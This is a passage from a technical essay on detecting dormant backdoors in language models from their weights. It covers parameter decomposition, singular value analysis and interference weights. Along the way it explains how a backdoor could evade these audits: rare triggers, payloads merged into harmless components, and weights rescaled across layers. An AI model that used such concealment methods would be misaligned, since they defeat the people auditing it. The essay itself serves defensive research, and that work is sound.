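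Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 ended up "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needs 205 of these (2.1%) at each position. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one in an attention layer responds to the word "it", and another, in an MLP, responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as ":" and ";". When the researchers rewrote the emoticon subcomponent's output direction to favour the letter "o", the model completed emoticons as surprised faces.

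How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones are kept. The table below gives the cross-entropy loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. The last column shows the point in training at which the original model reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
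| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together are almost a complete copy of the model. The small set marked as needed at each position is a much rougher copy, since it predicts text only as well as the model did 12% of the way through training.

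The adversarial results are weaker still. In the evaluation, the optimiser starts from scratch and searches for one value of $r$ per subcomponent that does damage across a whole batch of texts. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token in this vocabulary the same probability could not score above 10.8. With enough search, then, ablating only parts that count as unimportant can make the model confidently wrong.

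Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search. When features share directions, inactive circuits add many small errors that normally cancel out. An optimiser can ablate only the circuits with negative errors so that the positive ones add up, but the resulting error is little evidence of how the model works. Still, they suspect that much more robustness is possible than they achieved, and they haven't settled how much is enough. A part with an importance of 0 can therefore be ablated in most combinations without harm, but it may still do something.

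In a post announcing the paper, they call the approach more or less ready for models that people care about, but this has yet to be shown. Vigouroux and Sharkey's variant decomposes only what a model needs for chosen inputs. The largest model they decomposed has 12 layers and 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and they describe even this as tiny compared with frontier models.

### What happens to a dormant mechanism

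If a mechanism is dormant relative to the training text, the minimality losses push the importance of its parts towards 0, and the reconstruction losses do not push it back up as long as no permitted ablation activates the mechanism. Once the importance is 0 everywhere, four of the five losses do not depend on how the mechanism's weights are divided. The fifth, the remainder penalty, is lower when those weights are in subcomponents rather than in $\Delta$, but it does not depend on which subcomponents contain them.

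The protection against filler fails for the same reason. According to *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, spare subcomponents normally shrink to zero because anything left in them would change the output when a random mask switched it on. Weights that don't affect the output on the training text can remain in the spare subcomponents in any form.

The definition of "alive" also excludes some rare mechanisms. A subcomponent counts as dead if its importance is 1 on fewer than one position in a million and 0 elsewhere. Over 13 billion positions, a subcomponent just below this threshold would still have been needed about 13,000 times, which may be enough for training to shape it properly. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the gap between alive and dead subcomponents is usually sharp, so the threshold is reasonable. An auditor could lower it, but that would not reveal a mechanism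 whose trigger never occurs in the text.

Providing more subcomponents doesn't help either. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, and between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, by a slightly different count. They present this as an advantage over sparse dictionaries, which tend to split one concept into many narrow entries as they grow. It is an advantage for ordinary interpretability, but for an auditor it means that the extra subcomponents go unused instead of capturing rarer mechanisms.

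This is because VPD tells mechanisms apart by when the model needs them, which also causes problems for mechanisms that are always in use. A commenter on the announcement worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active too often for a method that relies on sparse use. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find parts that the model needs almost everywhere, but would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were used at every position. The commenter guessed that a circuit for deception might be used on one token in 10,000 during the original training. That would be often enough for VPD, as each batch would contain about three such tokens. But the author of a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary text never contains.

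Bushnaq and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that decomposing a model on a subset of its data would take less compute but would not find all the subcomponents. But the full training set is also only a subset of the inputs a model can receive.

### Neuron B under VPD

The two-switch network shows exactly what the losses determine and what they leave undetermined. The following argument is based on the losses, and nobody has published it as an experiment. Neuron B has the input weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1.5, and ordinary data never has both switches on.

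Suppose a decomposition splits B's weights into (3, 1) and (−2, 0), which add up correctly. With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, the sum that enters B's ReLU is

$$m_1(3x_1 + x_2) + m_2(-2x_1) - 1.5.$$

On the ordinary input (1, 0), ablating the second part leaves 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so B fires and the network outputs 16 instead of 1. To prevent this, the second part would need an importance of at least 0.75 whenever the first switch is on, which the minimality losses would penalize. Keeping (1, 1) in one piece incurs no penalty, because B stays below its threshold on ordinary data however much of the piece remains. The losses are therefore higher for the split into (3, 1) and (−2, 0).

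Splitting (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves the total loss exactly the same. On ordinary data at most one switch is on, so the sum never rises above −0.5, whatever the masks are, and both parts have an importance of 0. More generally, the total loss is unchanged for any split into $(a, b)$ and $(1-a, 1-b)$ with $a$ and $b$ both between −0.5 and 1.5, such as (1.4, −0.3) and (−0.4, 1.3). An auditor who read these last two parts separately would think that one responds to the first switch when the second is off, and the other to the second switch when the first is off, and would see no sign of a rule that needs both switches.

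B's output weight can end up in a live subcomponent, which is even less helpful. The network's last step adds A and 10 times B, so its weights are (1, 10). VPD could make this one subcomponent or split it into (1, 0) for A and (0, 10) for B. The two options have the same loss because B is always 0 on ordinary data. If VPD keeps (1, 10) together, the subcomponent is alive, because the network needs it whenever A is active. A researcher who looked at the inputs where it matters would conclude that it passes on A and label it harmless, even though it also contains the backdoor's payload.

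Vigouroux and Sharkey ran SPD on a toy network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then recovers all five. Only one input was ever active in the data they used, so the mechanisms for the other four were dormant there. SPD got the weights for the active input right. The weights for the other four inputs took arbitrary values within the subcomponents, and many dead subcomponents appeared with weights for every input except the active one. SPD therefore failed to separate four mechanisms that the network did contain, though the network is tiny and has no backdoor.

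They saw a similar result in their 12-layer language model when they ran ordinary parameter decomposition on only the two "import" lines for numpy and pandas. The subcomponents reproduced the model's outputs on both prompts, but ablating any of them also strongly affected the model's behavior on unrelated text. So subcomponents that looked specific to the two lines also contained weights from other mechanisms.

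Their variant fixes this by also training on a second stream of general text alongside the chosen prompts. On the second stream, $\Delta$ always stays on, and training makes the subcomponents interfere with that text as little as possible. Removing the parts specific to "numpy" and "pandas" then left other predictions almost unchanged. This protects mechanisms that the second stream activates, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears in neither stream.

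The choice of data also affects how finely the method divides active mechanisms. In the four-layer model, the full decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents on the two import prompts, while the variant trained on those prompts found 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that two parts can merge into one if they are always active together, in constant proportion, on the chosen data.

### Searching the unused weights

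One could reply that an auditor using VPD should look in the unused weights, because the sum leaves nothing out. The auditor could set aside the 9,972 live subcomponents and examine the other 28,940 and $\Delta$. They might also be able to do this without example texts. A rank-one subcomponent can only write along its direction $U_c$, whatever the input, and in the last layer the unembedding matrix can translate this direction into tokens. A dead subcomponent that pushed strongly towards "invalid" would deserve attention even if no text had activated it.

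This might work for a simple payload, but the search could miss one that shares a live subcomponent with something harmless, as B's output weight may. Some dead subcomponents may also contain interference rather than dormant mechanisms, and others may contain computation that the decomposition itself wrote into spare capacity, as Christensen and Smith warn. An auditor could look for the dangerous ones by testing which can change the output, but the adversarial tests show that ordinary unimportant parts can wreck the output too.

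Running the decomposition from several random starting points and keeping only the parts that recur would help filter out arbitrary parts, but it would probably also discard the dormant mechanisms the auditor is looking for. Agreement between runs is already modest. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when two full decompositions of the four-layer model are matched up, the average cosine similarity is 0.48 for the output directions and 0.51 for the input directions, where 1 would mean identical directions. Runs would probably agree even less on dormant mechanisms, because the losses don't determine how to divide them.

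Adding all the dead subcomponents and $\Delta$ together removes the arbitrary divisions among them. The sum is the original matrix minus its live subcomponents, and it contains the whole of any mechanism that shares nothing with those live subcomponents. But the sum is again a large matrix, and the auditor needs another way to decompose it without data.

$\Delta$ is also worth examining on its own. The remainder penalty kept it small, with a typical entry of about 0.0015, but fine-tuning tends to change individual weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned backdoor could be small enough to fit there. Leaving $\Delta$ out raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only 0.01, but this does not measure what $\Delta$ might do on a trigger.

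A more drastic option is to delete the unused weights without understanding them. If ordinary text doesn't need them, the owner loses little and also removes any backdoor they contain. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested something like this on the four-layer model for a different purpose. They kept only the 1,638 subcomponents that the model needs for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. On CSS, the reduced model stayed fairly close to the original, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, and the model tended to default to a single word, such as "the" in English text.

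This shows that keeping only what some chosen text requires can remove other abilities. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the second stream of general text had trained the decomposition to keep those other abilities out of the CSS parts. A divergence of 0.6 on the text the model was supposed to keep handling well is also a noticeable loss of quality. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how well their model works without its dead subcomponents, which an owner would want to know.

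### Decomposing a weight difference

Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest using VPD to decompose only the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, to study what fine-tuning teaches a model. An auditor could use this too. The base model's own leftovers would cancel out, and if the fine-tuning used a low-rank adapter, there would be only a few directions to decompose. VPD could then find the parts of the difference that ordinary prompts need. A backdoor would probably be in the remainder, because ordinary prompts don't need it. The auditor would still have to distinguish the backdoor from accidental effects of fine-tuning, and the losses would still not determine how to divide the remainder.

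Real backdoors may also be easier for VPD to find than neuron B, because they are not always completely dormant. Bulut's backdoored models gave the token "invalid" a higher probability even on tasks without the trigger. VPD compares whole probability distributions, so it could detect such an increase and give the backdoor some importance on ordinary text. But the increase would have to be large enough to outweigh the penalty on importance. If a single subcomponent raised a token's probability tenfold, a rough calculation with the weights above suggests that the raised probability would have to be at least about one in 5,000. An auditor could lower the penalty to detect smaller increases, but more subcomponents would then count as important everywhere.

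No published work appears to have tested parameter decomposition on a model with a planted backdoor, either on the full weights or on a weight difference. The experiment looks feasible because the code is public and the four-layer model is small. One could plant a backdoor in that model and decompose it twice, once using only clean text and once including triggered examples. The second run would show which subcomponents the backdoor needs. Comparing the two runs would show whether decomposition on clean text leaves the same weights in a few dead subcomponents, scatters them over many, or attaches them to live ones.

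## Singular vectors of a single model's weights

Parameter decomposition needs data to decide how to divide a matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra, uses only the matrix's own entries. It writes any matrix $W$ as

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\, u_i.$$

Each term in the second formula takes the component of the input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The input directions $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has at most 768 terms.

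A backdoor also reads a trigger and writes a payload, so an auditor might hope to find it as one entry in this list, even if no text has ever activated it.

### Turning a direction into words

If a singular vector lies in the residual stream, an auditor can translate it into tokens by taking its dot product with every token's vector in the embedding or unembedding matrix. For an output direction, the highest-scoring tokens are roughly those that the instruction makes more likely. For an input direction, they are the tokens that activate it most. The lowest-scoring tokens matter too, because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

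Directions over an MLP's neurons cannot be translated this way. The method can show what the MLP's first matrix reads and what its last matrix writes, but not which inputs lead to which outputs.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, translated the parameters of GPT-2 medium this way without running the model. They read the weight vectors of single neurons and listed the pairs of tokens that each attention head links most strongly, without using the SVD. Among the heads they picked by hand from the model's 384, some linked words by gender or geography and others linked parts of words. Their neuron examples came from the roughly 5% of neurons whose input and output weights shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, so they don't show how readable a typical neuron is.

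Comparing separately trained models gives better evidence that the translation captures something real. Dar and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models (older language models from Google) that differed only in their random starting point. After they translated the weights into token scores, each layer of one model tended to match the same layer of the other. Without the translation, the matches looked random.

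Later in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black got more readable token lists from GPT-2 medium by translating singular vectors instead of single neurons. One attention head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. They labelled by hand the top 40 directions from the first MLP matrix of each layer, 960 in total, and counted a direction as readable if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. Most directions in the later layers were readable, but few in the first five or so were. The strongest direction in a matrix usually listed only very common words, and most directions from about the hundredth on were unreadable. These matrices have 1,024 directions each, so roughly nine tenths of the directions in each remained unreadable. The same procedure found no themes in random matrices, so the themes come from training.

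Millidge and Black then deleted single directions. Deleting one about fire made the word "fire" less likely where the prompt called for it, and affected that word more than deleting other directions did. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. They also suspected that weights would reveal a model's average behaviour better than its extreme behaviour, which would be a problem for finding backdoors.

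Early layers are hard to read partly because the translation fails there. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) tested the translation on Gemma-2-2B by adding output directions to the residual stream and comparing the change in token scores with the change the translation predicts. The rank correlation for MLP directions was about 0.91 in the last layer but between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six, so the translated words in those early layers predicted almost nothing about the output. The translation skips the later layers, which transform whatever an early layer writes.

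### Methods built on the SVD

Several groups have since turned the idea into complete methods. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) decompose the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into "detector-effector units", in which one singular vector detects an input pattern and controls how strongly a paired vector affects the output. A second step, Subspace Contribution Analysis, measures each unit's direct contribution to the model's predictions. They report that the method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

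The gain in speed is believable, because the SVD requires no training. But a pathway can be dominant only relative to the prompts the model is run on. A dormant unit would contribute about zero and end up at the bottom of the ranking.

The best evidence that single directions can have identifiable functions comes from an image model. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed attention heads in the last four layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They had a language model pick out the directions related to backgrounds, then deleted them. On a test with birds shown against the wrong habitat, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%.

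Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free. The decomposition uses no data, but the labels come from a fixed list of concepts and CLIP's own text encoder. If the list has no entry for "a red apple", the researchers explain, simple matching may label that direction "apple" or "red". Their algorithm therefore describes each direction as a mixture of concepts, but even mixtures of 50 didn't reproduce every direction exactly. Replacing the last layer's directions with these mixtures hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary image benchmarks, so what the mixtures left out matters little for ordinary images. The missing part could still contain a detector for an unusual trigger without affecting the benchmark results.

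In a language model, the simplest matrix to read is the unembedding, since its outputs are already tokens. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed it for three models and printed 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions. Gemma-2-2B's strongest direction consists of English words spelled with the long s, a letter that went out of use around 1800. Few users type such words, so text that is rare in use can still strongly affect the weights, presumably if there was enough of it in training. Some directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B contained words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. These directions show that the model has learned those words, but not when it would use them.

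Miyashita also looks for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that hardly occur in the training data and can make a model behave erratically when they appear in a prompt. An auditor would want to know about these, because ordinary test prompts don't contain them. The score for a token $t$ is

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_k \sigma_k\, |U_{tk}|,$$

and unusually low scores are suspicious. In GPT-OSS-120B, the low scorers included a Chinese token already known to cause glitches. But the cutoff flagged 9,819 tokens in all, 4.9% of the vocabulary, and Miyashita did not measure how many of them cause any trouble. The SVD may not even be necessary here. The terms in the sum are the sizes of the token's coordinates along the singular directions, so the score mostly measures how long the token's vector is.

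### Why neuron B is not a singular vector

The two-switch network shows the main weakness of the SVD. Its first matrix has the row (1, 0) for neuron A and the row (1, 1) for neuron B. The SVD splits it into these two parts:

| Singular value | What the part reads | Written to A | Written to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.618 | $0.851x_1 + 0.526x_2$ | 0.526 | 0.851 |
| 0.618 | $-0.526x_1 + 0.851x_2$ | −0.851 | 0.526 |

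Neither part has the same input direction as A or B, and each part writes to both neurons. An auditor who studied only the weaker part would think that the network responds positively to the second switch and negatively to the first, but neither neuron follows that rule. The stronger part is a closer match to B, with an input direction only 13 degrees from B's, but it also drives A.

The reason is geometric. The directions that A and B read are 45 degrees apart, while singular vectors always have to be 90 degrees apart, so the SVD cannot return both. Mechanisms in a trained network have no obligation to be perpendicular, and under superposition they can't all be. (The parts found by parameter decomposition are free of this restriction.)

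The SVD can also fail to separate mechanisms that are perpendicular. If two of them have equal singular values, any rotation of the pair gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are close, a small change in the matrix can mix the two directions almost completely. This is common, because large matrices have hundreds of closely spaced singular values.

Singular values are not a reliable measure of importance either. Suppose someone divides B's input weights and bias by 100 and multiplies its output weight by 100. The network still gives the same output on every input, because a ReLU passes the factor straight through. But the first matrix is now

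$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values of about 1 and 0.01. Its input directions are almost exactly the two separate switches, so the rule that needs both is no longer visible in either part. An auditor who kept only the strong directions would discard B's connection to the second switch. The change does leave a conspicuous output weight of 1,000 in the next matrix. A more moderate factor would be harder to notice, and the gated units in current models allow the same exchange between two of their matrices.

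### What random weights would look like

An auditor who can't rely on the size of a singular value could ask instead whether it is surprising. Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of the random weights that training starts from. If a large matrix has $m$ rows, $n$ columns and independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the Marchenko-Pastur law places practically all of its singular values between

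$$s\,|\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m}| \quad \text{and} \quad s\,(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m}).$$

For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, the range is about 28$s$ to 83$s$. A singular value outside this range suggests that training has changed the matrix in an organised way. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so only unusually large values can fall outside the range.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the weights of the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with this prediction. The query, key and value matrices, which attention uses to select and fetch information, had singular values well above the random range. The matrix that writes attention's result back into the residual stream was close to the prediction. Several MLP matrices had some singular values above the random range and others below it.

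To test whether the unusual directions matter for real text, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and computed the principal directions of the activations entering each matrix. They then took each input singular vector's largest dot product with any of these directions. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, this overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped considerably within the random range. Two unrelated sets of directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.12 by chance. However, an overlap of 0.5 still leaves three quarters of the vector's squared length along other directions. The measure also counts a match with any principal direction, even one along which the activations hardly vary.

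The overlaps suggest that singular values stand out mainly where the matrix has adapted to common activations. A mechanism that reads an uncommon direction might be among the small singular values, which an auditor sorting from largest to smallest would reach last, or in the bulk, the large group of values that look random.

Suppose a rank-one mechanism of strength $\theta$ is added to a random matrix, with directions unrelated to the random entries. By a standard result in random matrix theory, it pushes a singular value out of the random range only if $\theta$ is greater than $s\,(mn)^{1/4}$. For the 768-by-3,072 matrix, this threshold is about 39$s$, less than half the upper limit of the range. Below the threshold, no single singular vector points noticeably towards the mechanism. A mechanism at the threshold changes a typical entry by less than 3% of its usual size. Trained weights aren't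 purely random, so this threshold won't apply exactly, but a mechanism could clearly be in the weights without standing out in the SVD.

Weights that look random can also be necessary. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one so that its weights stayed close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values barely affected the normal network but significantly lowered the other's accuracy. So if part of the spectrum matches the random prediction, that is only weak evidence that it does nothing.

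Small singular values may be especially relevant to backdoors added by fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. A later version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the directions with the smallest singular values. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning lets a model recover from earlier damage, whereas a model damaged afterwards has no such chance. Either way, an auditor of a fine-tuned model has good reason to examine the weakest directions.

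### Choosing among the directions

Computing the SVD requires no text, but researchers usually need text to decide which of the many directions to study. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) give every singular direction in a model a mask between 0 and 1 and train the masks on a particular task, such as choosing the right pronoun. As in VPD, the loss adds a penalty on the masks to the KL divergence from the original predictions, so a direction keeps a high mask only if removing it would change the model's predictions on the task. A direction that serves only a backdoor would therefore get a mask of 0. They found that a small share of the directions closely reproduces the model's original predictions on the task.

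Manvi and Tajreen instead select directions by how much the model uses them. On Wikipedia text, they measured the share of a layer's output, in squared size, that lies along each direction, and subtracted the share along a random direction. In the layer 12 MLP, the leading singular vectors averaged 0.015. When they split the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately, the average rose to 0.122. They conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix is a poor summary of how the model ordinarily uses it.

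The gap between the two kinds of direction is smaller than it looks. The default settings give 36 directions of each kind. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares can be added, and the total is about 0.54. The 36 strongest of 2,304 singular directions therefore carry about half of what this layer writes on ordinary text. The shares of the block directions would total more than 4, which is impossible for perpendicular directions, so many of them must point nearly the same way. The whole-matrix directions are useful for studying ordinary behaviour, but a dormant mechanism affects the measure only if its payload shares a direction with ordinary output.

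An auditor could avoid this selection by reading every direction. Gemma-2-2B has about 113,000 output directions in the matrices that write to its residual stream. At Millidge and Black's pace of three a minute, a person would need about 630 hours to label them, though a language model could do it much faster. The auditor would not need a trigger, because the labels come from the vocabulary. This would work best for a late-layer payload that consists of a few recognisable tokens and is strong enough to dominate a singular direction. Weaker payloads would be mixed into directions that the model also uses for ordinary text, unless the auditor could first subtract a trusted base model's weights.

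## Connections in the weights that ordinary inputs never use

A singular vector belongs to a single matrix, but a backdoor usually involves several. One part of the network detects the trigger and sends a signal to another part, which produces the payload. An auditor could look for that path by listing every connection between the model's features and examining the ones that ordinary text never uses. But superposition fills the list with unused connections that have no function.

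### How superposition creates connections

A model in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions have to overlap. Suppose a network must pass three features through two dimensions. It can keep them as far apart as possible by pointing them at 120 degrees to one another. If it reads each feature back along the same direction, the connections from the three inputs to the three outputs are

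$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The task requires only the 1s on the diagonal, which copy each feature to itself. The six entries of −0.5 exist because the directions overlap. When only one feature is active, these entries don't affect the final output, because a ReLU turns the −0.5 at the other two outputs into 0. When two features are active together, each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

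Each entry of this matrix is a virtual weight, the direct effect of one feature on another, computed from the weights alone. It is the dot product of the direction the first feature writes and the direction the second feature reads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) computed virtual weights between the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. Each of these features can write to several layers, so the paper adds up everything the first feature writes before the second feature reads. Virtual weights exclude effects that travel through attention or other features.

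Interference weights are virtual weights that result from superposition and serve no useful function, like the entries of −0.5. They are hard to discard by size alone because a large model has so many pairs of features that some overlap strongly by chance. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.06, but among the 16.8 million pairs between two sets of 4,096 random directions, the largest would be about a third of the value for identical directions.

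In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to represent 128 features in 16 dimensions while computing a known set of connections between them. The real connections and the interference overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. Olah and his coauthors suspect that interference is the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole.

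### Useful and useless connections in a tiny language model

A follow-up from Anthropic, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), found interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues described its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and computed every virtual weight between tokens, text positions, features and output scores. There are 331 million of these virtual weights, over 100 times the number of model parameters.

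One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which ends in the tokens "IN" and "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model can still complete the word because its other paths outweigh this connection.

To sort useful connections from interference, they gave each one two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a connection changes the model's predictions. For a virtual weight $w$ that leads to an output token, it is

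$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token, and the average covers about 537 million tokens of text. A large connection scores low if its source is seldom active, or if the token is practically ruled out whenever the source is active. The connection to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective connections from "IN".

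Helpfulness measures how much the loss rises when a connection is removed, so harmful connections have negative scores. It is the more direct measure but takes far more computing. Turner and colleagues estimated it only for samples of connections, mostly over a billion tokens.

Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Even after filtering, nobody could read the model. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, which suggests that tens of millions of connections help at least slightly.

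Both scores count against the connection to "utions", but they would also count against a backdoor. Bulut's redirect from "test" to "invalid" is always a mistake in text without poisoned examples. A connection that implements this redirect would therefore count as ineffective if the text never activates it and as harmful if it does.

### Joint activity and neuron B

Ameisen and colleagues had earlier filtered out interference with simpler scores. In an 18-layer research model, they looked at a feature that makes the model say the name of a game and found that many of its largest virtual weights led to unrelated features. They then rescaled each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by how much the source $i$ and the target $j$ are active together. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two activities, their two versions are

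$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\big], \qquad \text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

The names stand for expected residual attribution and its target-weighted variant. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise.

Sorting by TWERA made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. It also moved many connections with tiny virtual weights to the top, so the ranking depends heavily on the text. *Circuit Insights* considers this a limitation of TWERA as a weight-based method. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) goes further and defines interference as the overlap of two features' directions times the average product of their activities. By that definition, two features that are never active together can't interfere.

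The two-switch network shows what such a score does to a dormant mechanism. The table assumes that its three ordinary inputs are equally common.

| Connection | Weight | ERA |
|---|---|---|
| First switch to A | 1 | 0.33 |
| First switch to B | 1 | 0 |
| Second switch to B | 1 | 0 |
| A to output | 1 | 0.33 |
| B to output | 10 | 0 |

Every connection into or out of neuron B scores 0, including the strongest one in the network. TWERA is undefined for the connections into B because its formula divides by B's average activity, which is 0. The effectiveness score has the same weakness for the connection from B to the output, because the source activity $s$ is always 0.

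The central difficulty with filtering out interference is that it can also remove dormant mechanisms. Researchers usually dismiss a connection because its two ends are never active together on ordinary data, but this is also what makes a mechanism dormant. Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the top one in a million positive virtual weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They consider this suggestive of interference but not proof, because the sample might lack the crucial tokens. If an attacker has chosen the trigger, the sample almost certainly lacks them.

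Measuring joint activity also misses inhibitory connections. A strong negative weight can keep its target inactive whenever its source is active, so the two are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for "can't answer". A backdoor that suppressed a model's refusals in this way could score 0 even on text that contains the trigger.

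Even true interference may not be harmless. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that it helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

### Telling dormant connections from useless ones

An auditor without the trigger needs some other sign that a connection has a purpose, and unusual strength may be one. Zheng, Tang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022). For each channel (the output of one image filter), they used the weights to compute an upper limit on how strongly it can react to a change in the image. This limit correlated strongly with how much a backdoor's trigger changed the channel. Removing the channels with unusually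 high limits repaired the models as well as the leading defences of the time did, and required no images.

Strength looks less useful in language models. "IN" has a connection to each of 4,096 output tokens, and the strongest, to "utions", is useless and only about three times as large as the median. An attacker can also hide a strong connection by shifting some of its strength to the next layer, as the rescaled version of neuron B showed. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) combines strength with ordinary data and treats neurons as suspicious if they have large weights but contribute little to the normal task. This sensibly reverses the usual filter, but the same rule applied to connections would flag the one to "utions".

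An auditor might also be able to tell interference from a working mechanism by checking whether the connections continue through several layers. A working mechanism needs such a chain, while chance overlaps in one layer should have little to do with those in the next. But there are so many possible chains that some will be complete by chance. Suppose 4,096 input tokens connect to 4,096 features, which connect to 4,096 output tokens, and the auditor keeps only the strongest thousandth of the connections at each step. If the strengths are independent, about 69,000 complete chains will survive by chance.

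A chain is easier to pick out if it makes sense. Ameisen and colleagues found chains that perform addition after narrowing the search to features active on addition problems. In these chains, features for the two numbers lead to a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which leads to features for sums ending in 5. A backdoor's link between trigger and payload is arbitrary, so it would look as senseless to a reader as the link from "IN" to "utions".

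Other methods that read structure across layers depend on data at an earlier step. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how concepts in image models build on one another, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) identifies features that specialise in steering the next layer's attention. Both read the connections between features from the weights, but take the features from dictionaries trained on activations, so they miss any feature that never fired during that training.

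Measuring the effect on the loss requires data, but ordinary text is enough to narrow the search. Of the 331 million virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' model, about 15.9 million (4.8%) had an effectiveness of exactly zero. The connections of a completely dormant mechanism would be among them, but that is far too many to read, and the connections of a backdoor that slightly affects ordinary predictions, as Bulut's did, might not be included. Helpfulness would be much more informative if measured on the attacker's training data, because the backdoor's connections lower the loss on the poisoned examples, but auditors seldom have that data.

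Once two models have been trained, comparing their weights requires no text. When Olah and colleagues trained their simplest toy model twice from different random seeds, the real connections were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference in one run was unrelated to that in the other. Such a comparison could help find a dormant mechanism that both models learned from shared data, such as a response to a very rare pattern on the web. But it would mislead an auditor looking for a backdoor if the second model was trained on clean data, because the backdoor's connections would appear in only one run, just as interference does.

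### Networks with mostly zero weights

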